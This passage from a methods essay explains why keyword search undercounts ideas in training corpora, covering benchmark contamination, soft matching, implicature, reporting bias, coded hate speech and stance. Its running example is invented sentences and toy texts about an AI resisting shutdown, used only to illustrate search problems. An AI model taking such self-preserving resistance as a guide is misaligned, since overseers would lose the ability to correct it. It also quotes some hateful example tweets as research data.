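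*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) looks for semantic duplicates of test items in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. It defines a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. One test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does the same job by a different procedure, with different names and comments.

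Their search covered about 260 gigabytes of text, including 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages of training. They used an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar content get similar lists. For each test item and each training dataset, they took 100 of the closest passages and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a duplicate of the test item. They found at least one duplicate for every task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, which are harder and come from programming contests.

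Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how many of the duplicates the standard filters would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably make string matching look somewhat worse than it is. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which may have removed the easiest duplicates before the search. The definition also covers more than paraphrase, because it includes training examples that pose a more general problem than the test item or supply its key insight. Two programmers who independently write a function to flatten a list, for example, have not paraphrased each other. But the wider definition is more relevant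 to counting an idea, since authors can express the same idea without having read each other.

On 190 pairs labeled by people, the judge also missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was part of the other, and it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. Deeper searches found more duplicates. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, but 76% had a duplicate when the judge checked 100 matches per dataset.

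Models can learn from the content of a passage even when its wording differs from the test. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 87%. When they instead used newly generated stories with the same logical structure, accuracy rose to between 86% and 88%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded versions barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy. But the MuSR result shows that a string count can miss material that affects a model as much as an exact copy does.

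### Matching similar words

One response is to make the search tolerate different wording. *SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025) does this with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

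The program first replaces each word of the query with the set of all vocabulary words that are similar enough to it. "The jazz musician" becomes a sequence of three sets: one with "the", "a" and "this", one with "jazz", "blues" and "funk", and one with "musician", "singer" and "pianist". The program then looks up where members of the three sets occur one after another, and finds "a jazz pianist" and "a blues singer". Comparing vectors is slow, but the program does it only for the vocabulary, which is far smaller than the corpus.

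*SoftMatcha 2* extends the method to 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Its index can look up only one exact phrase at a time, and the number of possible phrases multiplies with every word of the query. The program therefore builds them up gradually. For the query "olympics gold medal", it works as follows:

1. It lists the expressions similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
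2. It extends each survivor with further words, keeping the results that are similar enough to "olympics gold" and occur in the corpus.
3. It does the same for the full query.

Most combinations of similar words never occur in any text, so the program discards them early. With this and two related shortcuts, each word added to the query multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3, compared with 5.2 without them. In a test on 400 English queries, 95% took less than 0.28 seconds.

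To score a whole phrase, the program combines the cosines c₁, c₂ and so on of its word pairs:

similarity = 1 − log_β [1 + Σ (β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1)], with β = 10,000

The formula's result stays close to the lowest cosine in the phrase, so one badly matched word gives the whole phrase a low score. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the cosine is 0.63 between "gold" and "bronze" and 0.85 between "medal" and "medals", and the formula gives 0.62. The program also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the" and a larger one for words that carry more information.

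A search for "olympics gold medalist" shows both the value and the weakness of this approach.

| Phrase found | Similarity | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| olympics gold medalist | 100% | 838 |
| olympics gold medallist | 89.1% | 456 |
| olympic gold medalist | 86.4% | 95,816 |
| olympics silver medalist | 84.8% | 500 |
| olympic gold medallist | 82.0% | 22,506 |

The four phrases about gold medalists occur 119,616 times, and an exact search for the query finds only 0.7% of these. However, the phrase about silver medalists scores higher than the British spelling of "olympic gold medalist", so any cutoff that admits the British spelling also admits the phrase about silver medalists. Word vectors reflect the contexts words appear in, and words with different or even opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. In an example from Deguchi and colleagues, the query "John was born in" also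 returns "Edward had died in May 1910". A soft search for "the AI refused to be shut down" could well return "the AI agreed to be shut down".

*SoftMatcha 2* also reports how much soft matching adds to a check for leaked test questions. The check covered 2,564 items from seven benchmarks and applied the same 80% rule as Xu and colleagues, but to strings of ten tokens instead of 50 characters. Exact matching flagged 338 items. Accepting strings with a similarity of at least 0.6 added 36 more, and the researchers read all 36 and found that 29 were real leaks. In 18 of those, the corpus had the same text with a small change, such as an added comma, and in the other 11 it had the same problem with different numbers. For example, one item reads "The sum of two numbers is 25 and their difference is 11", and the corpus has "The sum of two numbers is 139 while their difference is 19."

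Soft matching found only about 9% more than the exact search had flagged. The comparison with Olmo 3 is not direct, because the tests, the corpora and the definitions of a duplicate all differ. Soft matching finds little beyond near-copies because it requires most of an item's ten-token strings to have a counterpart with similar words in the same order. An added comma or a different number has little effect on these matches, but a real rewording changes the word order and word count.

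Yoneda and colleagues note that their program, *SoftMatcha 2*, compares single words and so cannot recognize that "U.S." and "United States" mean the same thing. In the shutdown example, it may match "shut" with "switch" and "down" with "off", but it cannot match "shut down" with "deactivate" or "pull the plug on". They suggest adding up the vectors of neighboring words, which would help with such phrases but greatly increase the number of candidates to look up.

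Vectors for whole passages avoid this problem, but Deguchi and colleagues consider them too coarse for precise searches because they tend to return text on the same topic. Spiesberger and colleagues found that between 15% and 40% of CodeForces and MBPP matches were not duplicates, even with a similarity above 0.8, so they needed a judge to read the passages, which is no longer lexical search.

### Query expansion for technical terms

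Lists of terms work better when writers agree on what to call things, as the legal phrases in the Quebec decisions suggested. Query expansion means adding terms to a query so that it matches more wordings. Salton describes the standard techniques: adding synonyms, related terms and broader terms, and reducing words to their stems, so that "analy" matches "analyst", "analysis" and "analyzer".

The results he reports for technical collections are far better than those from the lawsuit. In a NASA test, searches of 44,000 titles and abstracts on aerospace had an average recall of 78% and precision of 63%. Broader queries raised recall but lowered precision in a test of Medlars, the medical search service of the US National Library of Medicine. This was not a test of free text, because indexers had labeled each article with terms from a fixed vocabulary. The narrowest searches had 19% recall and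 80% precision, close to the figures for STAIRS, while broad ones had 89% recall and 20% precision. A broad query is the better starting point for a count, because a reader can weed out the false matches afterwards.

More terms do not guarantee a better search. When the NASA searchers could also use a thesaurus of associated concepts, average recall fell to 73% and precision to 52%. Adding alternatives to a fixed query can't lower its recall, so the searchers presumably wrote different queries when they had the thesaurus.

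Part of the shutdown idea has a settled vocabulary. Researchers in AI safety use "corrigibility" for the property of not resisting correction or shutdown, and they discuss the "shutdown problem" and the "off-switch game". A query with these terms and their variants, combined with "AI" to exclude older uses of "corrigible", would probably find a large share of the technical papers. With known papers as the reference set, King and colleagues' method could suggest terms the searcher forgot. The result would be a reasonable count of papers in that research field, but it would miss most expressions of the wider idea. In the toy corpus, the idea appears in two stories, an essay, a film review and a forum post, whose writers had no reason to use these terms.

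## What a text implies or takes for granted

A longer list of synonyms does not help a search find a passage like the story about Marta and the ship, because the story never puts the shutdown idea into words. Philosophers of language distinguish several kinds of unstated content, and some are easier to find by search than others.

### Saying, implicating and presupposing

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of implied meaning in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He imagines someone asking how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and being told that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". Grice uses "said" for what is close to the conventional meaning of the words, here that the friend has not gone to prison. The speaker also suggests something else, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who gives in to temptation, and Grice calls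 this an implicature.

Hearers can work out implicatures because they assume speakers are cooperating. Grice divides this expectation into maxims: speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When someone answers a question about a job with a seemingly unrelated remark about prison, the hearer assumes the remark is relevant and looks for a thought that would make it so.

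A presupposition is information that a speaker takes for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes, through the word "stopped", that China used to stockpile them. The presupposition remains if the sentence is negated ("China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals") or turned into a question. Implicatures, which a speaker suggests without stating, usually don't survive these changes. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction. Someone who has implied that a man might steal can add "and I don't mean that he would ever steal", whereas adding "but it never stockpiled any" to the sentence about China sounds confused. Bottyan reviewed the six features by which Grice characterized implicatures and argues that only whether they can be cancelled works as a practical test.

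The idea that an AI resists shutdown can enter a text in all three ways:

| How the idea enters | Invented example | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Said | "The AI resisted being switched off." | The words state it. |
| Implicated | Asked whether the AI let her turn it off, an engineer answers, "We had to cut the power to the building." | The hearer infers it from the drastic measure. |
| Presupposed | "The AI stopped resisting shutdown in March." | "Stopped" takes earlier resistance for granted. |

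A search for "AI", "resisting" and "shutdown" would find the presupposition because the sentence contains those words. Many presuppositions are harder to find. The words that trigger them include some as common as "the", "before" and "know", so searching for trigger words alone would return almost every document.

### Why no list covers an implicature

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, give a definition that makes the role of context explicit. They write G(b | c, u) for the probability that the participants in a conversation jointly give to a belief b, after an utterance u in a context c. The utterance implicates b if

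G(b | c, u) > G(not b | c, u)

A list of search terms specifies only the words in u, and the same words can lose the implicature in a different context. For example, the engineer's remark about cutting the power implies nothing about an AI that resists if it answers the question "How did you put out the electrical fire?"

Sentences with no shared meaning can also produce the same implicature. When asked whether the AI let her turn it off, the engineer could have answered "Does anyone have an axe?", "The lights are still on, aren't they?" or "I've sent everyone home." A very patient searcher could collect paraphrases by looking for expressions that mean the same thing, but these answers have in common only that each gives the hearer a reason to believe the AI resisted. An unlimited number of facts could provide such a reason in some situation, so no list of sentences to search for can be complete.

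### Norms that nobody states

Norms are shared rules about what people ought to do. Because a cooperative speaker leaves out what the audience already knows, writers seldom state a norm that everyone accepts. Few adults have any reason to write "People should keep their promises". They write things like these invented sentences:

> I know I said I'd come, but the car broke down.
>
> She had promised her brother, so she went.
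>
> He gave his word and then didn't even call.

The first sentence offers an excuse, which makes sense only if staying away would otherwise have been wrong. The second treats the promise as enough explanation and doesn't say why a promise is a reason to go. The third blames someone. All three rely on the rule about promises, but none states it, and only one contains a form of the word "promise".

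In the toy corpus, the remark "my smart speaker refuses to turn off" is a complaint only because its author takes for granted that a machine should turn off when told to, a norm that people rarely state.

A low count of explicit statements of a norm is hard to interpret. Few writers may hold the norm, or nearly all of them may hold it and see no need to mention it. The count could even rise as the norm loses support, because people start to argue for it.

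### Reporting bias

The same habit distorts what text reveals about ordinary events. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the gap between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it. They took phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006, and compared some of them with American accident statistics for that year. Dividing the mentions by the crashes gives a rough idea of the distortion:

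| Type of crash | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The last column is approximate because the web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries, but no plausible correction would remove a gap this large. The word "murdered" occurred almost five times as often as "hugged". A program that extracted general facts from text inferred 934,721 times that a person may have eyes and 1,568 times that a person may have a spleen.

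Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly by Grice's maxim about giving the right amount of information and partly by people's wish to be interesting. People also mention unsurprising things if they care about them. For example, a report on a forest fire lists the homes destroyed but not the chipmunks killed. The bias therefore varies with subject and genre, so no single factor can correct for it.

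"Was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, probably because punctuality is the norm and people comment when someone fails to meet it. The counts therefore don't show that people are late 15 times as often as they are punctual.

Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for constructions that reveal such expectations. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker thought it might break, and "The tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have some. A search can find some of these constructions by matching strings such as "but it didn't". However, an expectation is not necessarily a norm. People expect a tree to have branches, but they don't blame it for having none. To find norms, a researcher also needs signs of blame, excuse or apology, and someone has to judge what the blame is for.

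Later work has found the same bias in other kinds of text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines image captions, which can be compared with the pictures they describe. In LAION, a collection of web captions, keywords for counting objects occurred in 8.8% of captions. After checking a sample of 100 by hand, Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 1.7% of captions actually counted something visible in the image. In COCO, a smaller set written by paid annotators, the figures were 10.8% and 10.4%. The keywords were right about one time in five in LAION and almost always in COCO.

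In one experiment, people captioned the same 100 images under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 2% of the captions contained a real negation and 2% a relation in time, such as one event happening before another. With instructions that asked for both, the shares rose to 52% and 44%, so people could see and describe these things but normally chose not to. A larger corpus does not solve the problem if its writers have the same habits, and training on more captions did little to improve how models handle negation or time. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reviews studies finding that language models can overcome reporting bias to some extent but still tend to reflect the biases of their training text.

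### Hostility without hostile words

Attitudes can be as hard to find as norms, especially when authors have a reason to hide them. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset of implicit hate speech, which disparages a group through coded or indirect language. One example, "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white", contains no insult but implies that people who aren't white make a place worse.

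ElSherief and colleagues started with 4.7 million tweets posted by American hate groups' accounts between 2015 and 2017. They selected tweets with words typical of each group's ideology and used a classifier and lists of offensive words to remove openly hateful ones. Crowd workers then labeled 933 tweets in a sample as explicitly hateful, 4,909 as implicitly hateful and 13,291 as not hateful. These proportions depend on how the tweets were selected, so they do not show how common implicit hate is on Twitter. Trained annotators sorted the implicitly hateful tweets into six categories, such as threats, stereotypes and claims that white people are the real victims of racism. Others recorded which group each tweet targeted and what it implied.

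The best detector was BERT, a neural language model, which ElSherief and colleagues trained on these labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 70.4 out of 100. A simpler classifier that learned weights for words and short phrases scored 64.4, so vocabulary carries some information about implied hostility. But part of that information concerns the topic. The neural models wrongly flagged many harmless tweets that contained words like "Jew" or "Black", because those words were common in the hateful examples. Among 100 hateful tweets that the best detector missed, 15% contained coded symbols and 19% depended on a link between clauses, as in "I like him and he's white".

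Sorting implicit hate into finer categories has remained difficult. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a large language model's direct judgments on the same dataset. The model scored 0.70 out of 1 at separating hate from other posts, slightly below the 0.72 of a classifier that saw only the post. It scored 0.26 at assigning the categories, while the classifier scored 0.51. A count of implicit threats would therefore be much less reliable than a count of implicit hate as a whole.

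The presence or absence of offensive words can be a misleading sign of hate, as two Chinese comments in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) show. One praises a player's skill with heavy swearing and is labelled "no hate". The other politely calls someone's movements proficient, "as expected from a cotton picker", and is labelled "hate".

### Codes for insiders

Dogwhistles are expressions with a second meaning that only part of the audience is supposed to notice. To many listeners, "cosmopolitan" means worldly, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) collected 340 dogwhistles, with more than 1,000 spellings and variants, from research papers, news reports and online glossaries.

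Mendelsohn and colleagues then counted speeches in the US Congress between 1920 and 2020 that contained racial dogwhistles. The share began to rise in the civil rights era and kept rising until the 1990s, which matches historians' accounts of politicians replacing open racism with coded appeals. But they acknowledge that the search could not separate coded uses from literal ones, and warn that the literal meaning may be more common for many of these terms. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which can refer to a bean or imply that a man is liberal and therefore weak.

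A name can stop working as a dogwhistle while people continue to use it, as happened with "Willie Horton". In 1988, supporters of George Bush's presidential campaign ran a television advertisement about Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder who had committed rape while on leave from prison. At first, very conservative members of Congress used the name. After critics exposed the advertisement as racist, the speakers who mentioned him were increasingly liberal, and the name no longer worked as a dogwhistle. A count of the name would combine the coded appeals with later criticism of them.

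Mendelsohn and colleagues filled 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary group names, slurs or dogwhistles. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity filter, rated the versions with dogwhistles as much less toxic than the others. Recall is especially hard to measure for coded speech because nobody has a complete list of codes. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for examples of dogwhistles, it produced 45% of the expressions in their glossary, but the share it found of all existing dogwhistles is unknown.

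A term is much easier to decode when seen in use. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums, Incels and Stormfront. Without examples, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms. With detailed instructions and ten posts containing the term, it correctly defined 90.3%. It still got "apache" wrong, which the forum uses in a transphobic joke, because all ten sampled posts happened to be about helicopters. On Stormfront, which relies more on acronyms and symbols, the model reached only 73.5%.

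Codes also change quickly, because their users invent new ones when outsiders learn the old ones. The ways of making a code may be more stable. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) gave three language models a classification of these mechanisms instead of a list of known terms. On 2,000 labeled posts from TikTok and Bluesky, the models detected coded language better with it than with four earlier classifications or none. This approach is promising for counting, but it replaces lexical search with a model's judgment, and models differ. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on Chinese product and service reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but with more false alarms, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision, so the two would produce different frequencies for the same corpus.

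### How well language models recover implied meaning

*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) reports that some leading models come close to human performance on selected tests of implicature, while smaller ones often interpret text literally. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) found that models did better when the prompt included a summary of Grice's theory or of relevance theory, a later account of how hearers infer meaning.

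Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested a wider range of material, with 271 implicatures that linguists had checked. For each, a model had to decide whether the implied belief was true. The comparison with people depends on where the implicature came from:

| Source of the implicature | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" suggesting "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Causal links left unstated in news articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
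| Short dialogues from earlier test sets | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Recorded telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

In one telephone conversation, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home. In the last two rows, the model is the best of those tested. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so 60% is not necessarily a limit.

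In a control experiment, the prompt left out both the utterance and its context, yet two models still got every "some" item right because they already rated "not all" as likely. Higher scores would not necessarily fix this problem. The definition of implicature above has the same gap, because it requires only that the belief be more probable than its negation after the utterance, even if it was just as probable before. A count based on such a model could include texts that don't convey the idea, if the idea is a popular one. For example, a model that rates fictional computers as likely to fight for survival might label a story as one about resistance when the ship's computer is only locking the doors for the night.

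### Whether there is anything to count

One could object that a text contains only words and that readers supply the rest. If two readers infer different things from the same passage, an implied idea has no true frequency, and it makes no sense to say that a search missed it.

Literal meaning depends on readers, as implied meaning does. Grice's example is "He is in the grip of a vice", which could be about a bad habit or a workshop tool. To know what the speaker has said, a hearer must know who "he" is, when the speaker is talking and which sense of "vice" is meant. If dependence on readers ruled out counting implications, it would rule out counting assertions too. Counting implications requires competent readers to draw the same inference, and speakers rely on this when they imply something. Researchers can test it by measuring annotator agreement.

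Agreement between annotators is mixed. Two linguists who judged whether implicatures were plausible for Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues agreed 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Kappa was low because they found most items plausible, so they would have agreed about 77% of the time by chance. A variant that sets chance agreement at 50% gives 0.70. For the hate speech data, at least two of three crowd workers chose the same label for 95.3% of tweets, but all three did so for only 45.6%. On the finer categories, crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time. Three research assistants reached a kappa of 0.61 after several training sessions and 0.55 in a later check.

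This is enough to justify counting some implied content, such as whether a tweet disparages a group. However, annotators may agree partly because the training sessions taught them the same rules. A researcher who reports the rules can still say how many texts meet them, but cannot claim that ordinary readers would notice the same content.

People also agree more easily on an implicature when someone else has already written it down. The linguists only had to accept or reject a statement. ElSherief and colleagues had two people describe in their own words what each tweet implied, then scored a model's descriptions by their word overlap with these. The score was 58.9 when averaged over the two people and 75.3 when only the closer description counted. The two scores would have been equal if both people had always written the same thing. Some of the gap comes from different wordings of the same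 implicature, but some implicatures are open to more than one reading. Grice gives two quite different readings of the remark about prison and leaves room for more.

For dogwhistles, high agreement between annotators can be misleading. Outsiders may all agree that a speech about "cosmopolitan" elites concerns well-traveled people, giving an excellent kappa, while insiders would agree on a different meaning. Researchers therefore need to state which audience's reading they are counting. They can seldom recruit insiders, who have little incentive to explain their codes. de Kock and colleagues instead used sociologists who specialize in the two forums. In a pilot, an author's judgments of which words were in-group language matched those of the two specialists with kappas of 0.76 and 0.79.

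Counting the texts that take a universal norm for granted is of little use because nearly all of them do. Readers would probably accept that news reports, witness statements, product reviews and recipes all assume that people should tell the truth, so the prevalence of that norm is close to 100%. Researchers can get a more useful count by narrowing the question to passages that excuse, blame or praise someone for lying or telling the truth.

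## Quotation, irony and fiction

A search misses an idea that a text implies without using the words for it. It also matches texts that express a view their authors do not hold. Such a text can still meet the rule for presence discussed earlier, so a researcher who wants to count how often people accept an idea also has to establish stance, the attitude that an author, narrator or character takes toward something.

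### One sentence in seven settings

Document 4 in the toy corpus is an essay claiming that an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers. Other writers can repeat this claim word for word without agreeing with it.

| Setting | Invented text | Who holds the view |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | An AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers. | The author |
| Mention | The sentence "An AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers" has eleven words. | Nobody |
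| Negation | It is not true that an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers. | Nobody, and the author rejects it |
| Quotation | "An AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers," the senator told reporters. | The senator |
| Irony | Of course an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers. My toaster has already hired a lawyer. | Nobody, and the author mocks it |
| Character | "An AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers," said Marta. The captain laughed. | Marta, who does not exist |
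| Narrator | I was the only guard on the night shift who knew that an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers. | The guard, who does not exist either |

An exact search for the ten words from "AI" to "servers" finds all seven texts, but only the essay's author asserts the claim.

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. A writer uses a sentence about AI to talk about AI, but only mentions it when remarking on its length. Mentions are common in dictionaries, language lessons and research on language. For example, Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary lists dogwhistles to explain them, so a search for coded racist appeals would return the glossary among its best matches.

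A program can detect some negation by checking for words like "not". *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011), a study of the tone of company reports, treated a positive word as negated if "no", "not", "none", "neither", "never" or "nobody" occurred within the three words before it. This rule catches "did not benefit", but a three-word rule misses the negation in the table, where "fight" is the sixth word after "not". A six-word rule would catch it, but would also wrongly treat "fight" as negated in "This is not a drill: an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers". Many rejections also contain no negative word, such as "It is a myth that an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers."

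Loughran and McDonald applied their negation rule only to positive words, because companies often negate positive words to report bad news but seldom negate negative ones, as in "not downgraded". They argue that "felony" remains negative even in "whose felony conviction was overturned". That is reasonable for measuring tone, since few companies would choose to mention a felony. But a researcher counting guilty executives would have to exclude that phrase.

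Quotation makes it hard to decide whose stance to count. When a reporter quotes a senator's view, the reporter may share it, reject it or have no opinion, and the newspaper may have printed it because readers will find it ridiculous. Quotation marks would help a program find some of these cases, but indirect speech doesn't use them ("The senator thinks an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers"), and writers also use them for emphasis, titles and sarcasm.

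### Negative words in company reports

Researchers who measure attitudes in large collections have often ignored these distinctions and counted words from lists of positive and negative terms. They hope that quotations, negations and odd uses are rare or random enough to average out. In finance, many studies measured the tone of company reports and news using the negative list from the Harvard dictionary of the General Inquirer, the 1960s program. A fixed list is appealing because researchers can't pick the words that suit their hypothesis.

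Loughran and McDonald tested the list on 50,115 annual reports that 8,341 American companies filed between 1994 and 2008, a total of 2.5 billion words. Before testing, they added inflected forms such as plurals, expanding the list from 2,005 words to 4,187. They found that 73.8% of all matches came from words that they judged not to be typically negative in financial documents.

| Word on the negative list | Share of all matches | Usual role in a company report |
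|---|---|---|
| tax | 4.83% | names an ordinary payment |
| costs | 4.61% | describes operations |
| capital | 3.62% | names money for the business |
| board | 2.13% | "board of directors" |
| foreign | 1.68% | describes international operations |
| vice | 1.52% | "vice-president" |

On average, 3.79% of the words in a report were on the list. If 73.8% of these are harmless, only about 1% of the words in a report are negative words from the list. Loughran and McDonald classified each word by its most likely use, rather than judging each passage where it appeared. Some of the "costs" must have been bad news, and some of the "losses" were probably routine accounting.

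Harmless words that are counted as negative distort results in different ways, depending on where they occur. A word like "tax", which nearly every company uses, mostly adds noise and makes a real relationship harder to detect. "Mine" is worse because it is common in one industry. It accounted for over 25% of the negative matches in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines Corporation. "Cancer" is similarly common in reports by drug companies, and "crude" in those by oil companies. A researcher using the list could therefore link a financial trait to pessimism when it actually reflects the companies' industry.

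Loughran and McDonald built a list of 2,337 words for finance by going through all words that occurred in at least 5% of the reports. About half of these were also on the expanded Harvard list, while others, such as "litigation" and "misstatement", were new. To compare the lists, they sorted the reports into five groups by their share of negative words and looked at each company's stock return, relative to the market, from the filing date through the third day after it. Returns showed no pattern with the Harvard list, but with the new list, companies whose reports had more negative words tended to have lower returns. The correlation was weak, at −0.021, compared with −0.004 for the Harvard list.

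They also tried giving less weight to common words. If a word occurs n times in a report and in d of the N reports, its weight is

weight = (1 + log n) / (1 + log a) × log(N / d)

where a adjusts for the length of the report. "Loss" occurs in more than 90% of the reports, so the last factor is at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, and the word almost drops out. With these weights the two lists gave similar results. But the formula has no information about meaning. It reduces the weight of "loss", which is often bad news, as readily as that of "tax", and it favors words that occur in few reports, which could include an industry's own vocabulary.

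### An angry pager

A striking failure of a word list came from a study of September 11, 2001. Psychologists at the University of Mainz analyzed the text messages that more than 85,000 American pagers received that day, using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words from lists for different emotions. Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010) reported that Americans had reacted with increasing anger as the day went on rather than with sadness or fear, which surprised the psychologists.

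Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, looked up the anger words in their original messages. The 280,074 text messages contained 16,624 anger words, and 5,974 of them (36%) came from nearly identical messages to a single pager. Each asked someone to reboot a computer in a certain cabinet and included the word "CRITICAL". LIWC lists "critical" as an anger word because it can mean disparaging, but in these messages it almost certainly meant urgent. A computer had also sent them, so they had no angry author.

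The misread message distorted the results only because a computer sent it repeatedly. The first one arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the pager was receiving about 552 an hour. People sent fewer messages as the afternoon went on, so the automatic ones made up a growing share of the total and apparent anger rose. The correlation between the time of day and anger words per message was 0.84 with the automatic messages and 0.20 without them.

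*2.3.9 Dirty*, a section of Bit by Bit, a textbook on social research with digital data, recounts the case and concludes that removing the pager eliminates the apparent increase completely. In Pury's own figures, however, the average number of anger words per message still doubled after the first attack, from 0.019 to 0.039, even with the pager removed. The continued climb during the rest of the day did disappear, since the remaining correlation of 0.08 was not statistically significant. According to Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*, the original researchers accepted that the pager messages had distorted their finding for anger but not those for sadness or anxiety.

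Pury recommends reading samples of each key word in context and looking for repeated false matches. This works well when a single source causes most of the error, because even a small sample would contain several copies of the same message. It would work less well when the errors come from thousands of people who each use a word in an unexpected way.

### Love, laughter and unhappy counties

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, found an error of that second kind. They compared the language of over a billion tweets with 1.73 million responses to a Gallup survey on well-being, across 1,208 US counties. Counties whose residents used more words from LIWC's positive emotion list tended to be less satisfied with life, with a correlation of −0.21. The correlation was even more negative, at −0.27, for LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common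 words with average happiness ratings.

A few common words caused most of the problem. "Lol", "love" and "good" accounted for about a quarter of all matches with the LIWC list, and all three were more frequent in counties with lower well-being and lower incomes. People write "lol" to show amusement, but also to flirt, soften a remark or be sarcastic. The misleading words were most frequent in the South and Southeast. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the list was measuring regional habits of speech, which happen to correlate with income.

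Removing those three words changed the list's correlation with happiness in the survey from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. These correlations are still weak, and the researchers could identify the harmful words only because they had a survey to compare with. Someone who counts attitudes in a pretraining corpus has no survey of its authors, and would be unlikely to think of deleting "love" from a list of positive emotions.

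Adjusting both samples to match the census by age, gender, income and education left the pattern largely unchanged, so Twitter's unrepresentative users were not the only cause of the error. Among 2,321 Facebook users who answered the same questions, the correlation between LIWC's positive words and life satisfaction was 0.04, which made the list nearly useless for comparing individuals as well as misleading for comparing counties.

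Models that learned from examples did better. The best, which Jaidka and colleagues trained on both county tweets and the survey answers, reached correlations between 0.51 and 0.64. But such a model predicts who is happy, not necessarily who expresses happiness. It can learn, for instance, that "taxes", "penalty" and "mortgages" are signs of well-being, because prosperous people mention them more. A tweet complaining about taxes would then raise the county's score, which is fine for estimating well-being but wrong for measuring the tweet's stance.

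### Recognizing irony

Word lists can't solve the problem of stance, as the ironic text about the toaster shows. Its first sentence could come from a sincere essay, and only the second reveals that the author is joking. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested whether language models detect irony, using short scenes written for the test and dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. For each ironic remark, the model chose among four interpretations. Ten native speakers answered the questions about the sitcom.

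| Reader | Correct on purpose-written scenes | Correct on sitcom dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 48% |
| Average of eight models | 66% | 54% |
| Native speakers | not tested | 85% |

The best model in the test did better than the people, so software can now recognise irony. But accuracy depends heavily on the model, and a researcher with a trillion tokens to label will be tempted to use a small, cheap one. Four of the eight models tested had fewer than ten billion parameters, and none of those four got more than 47% of the sitcom questions right.

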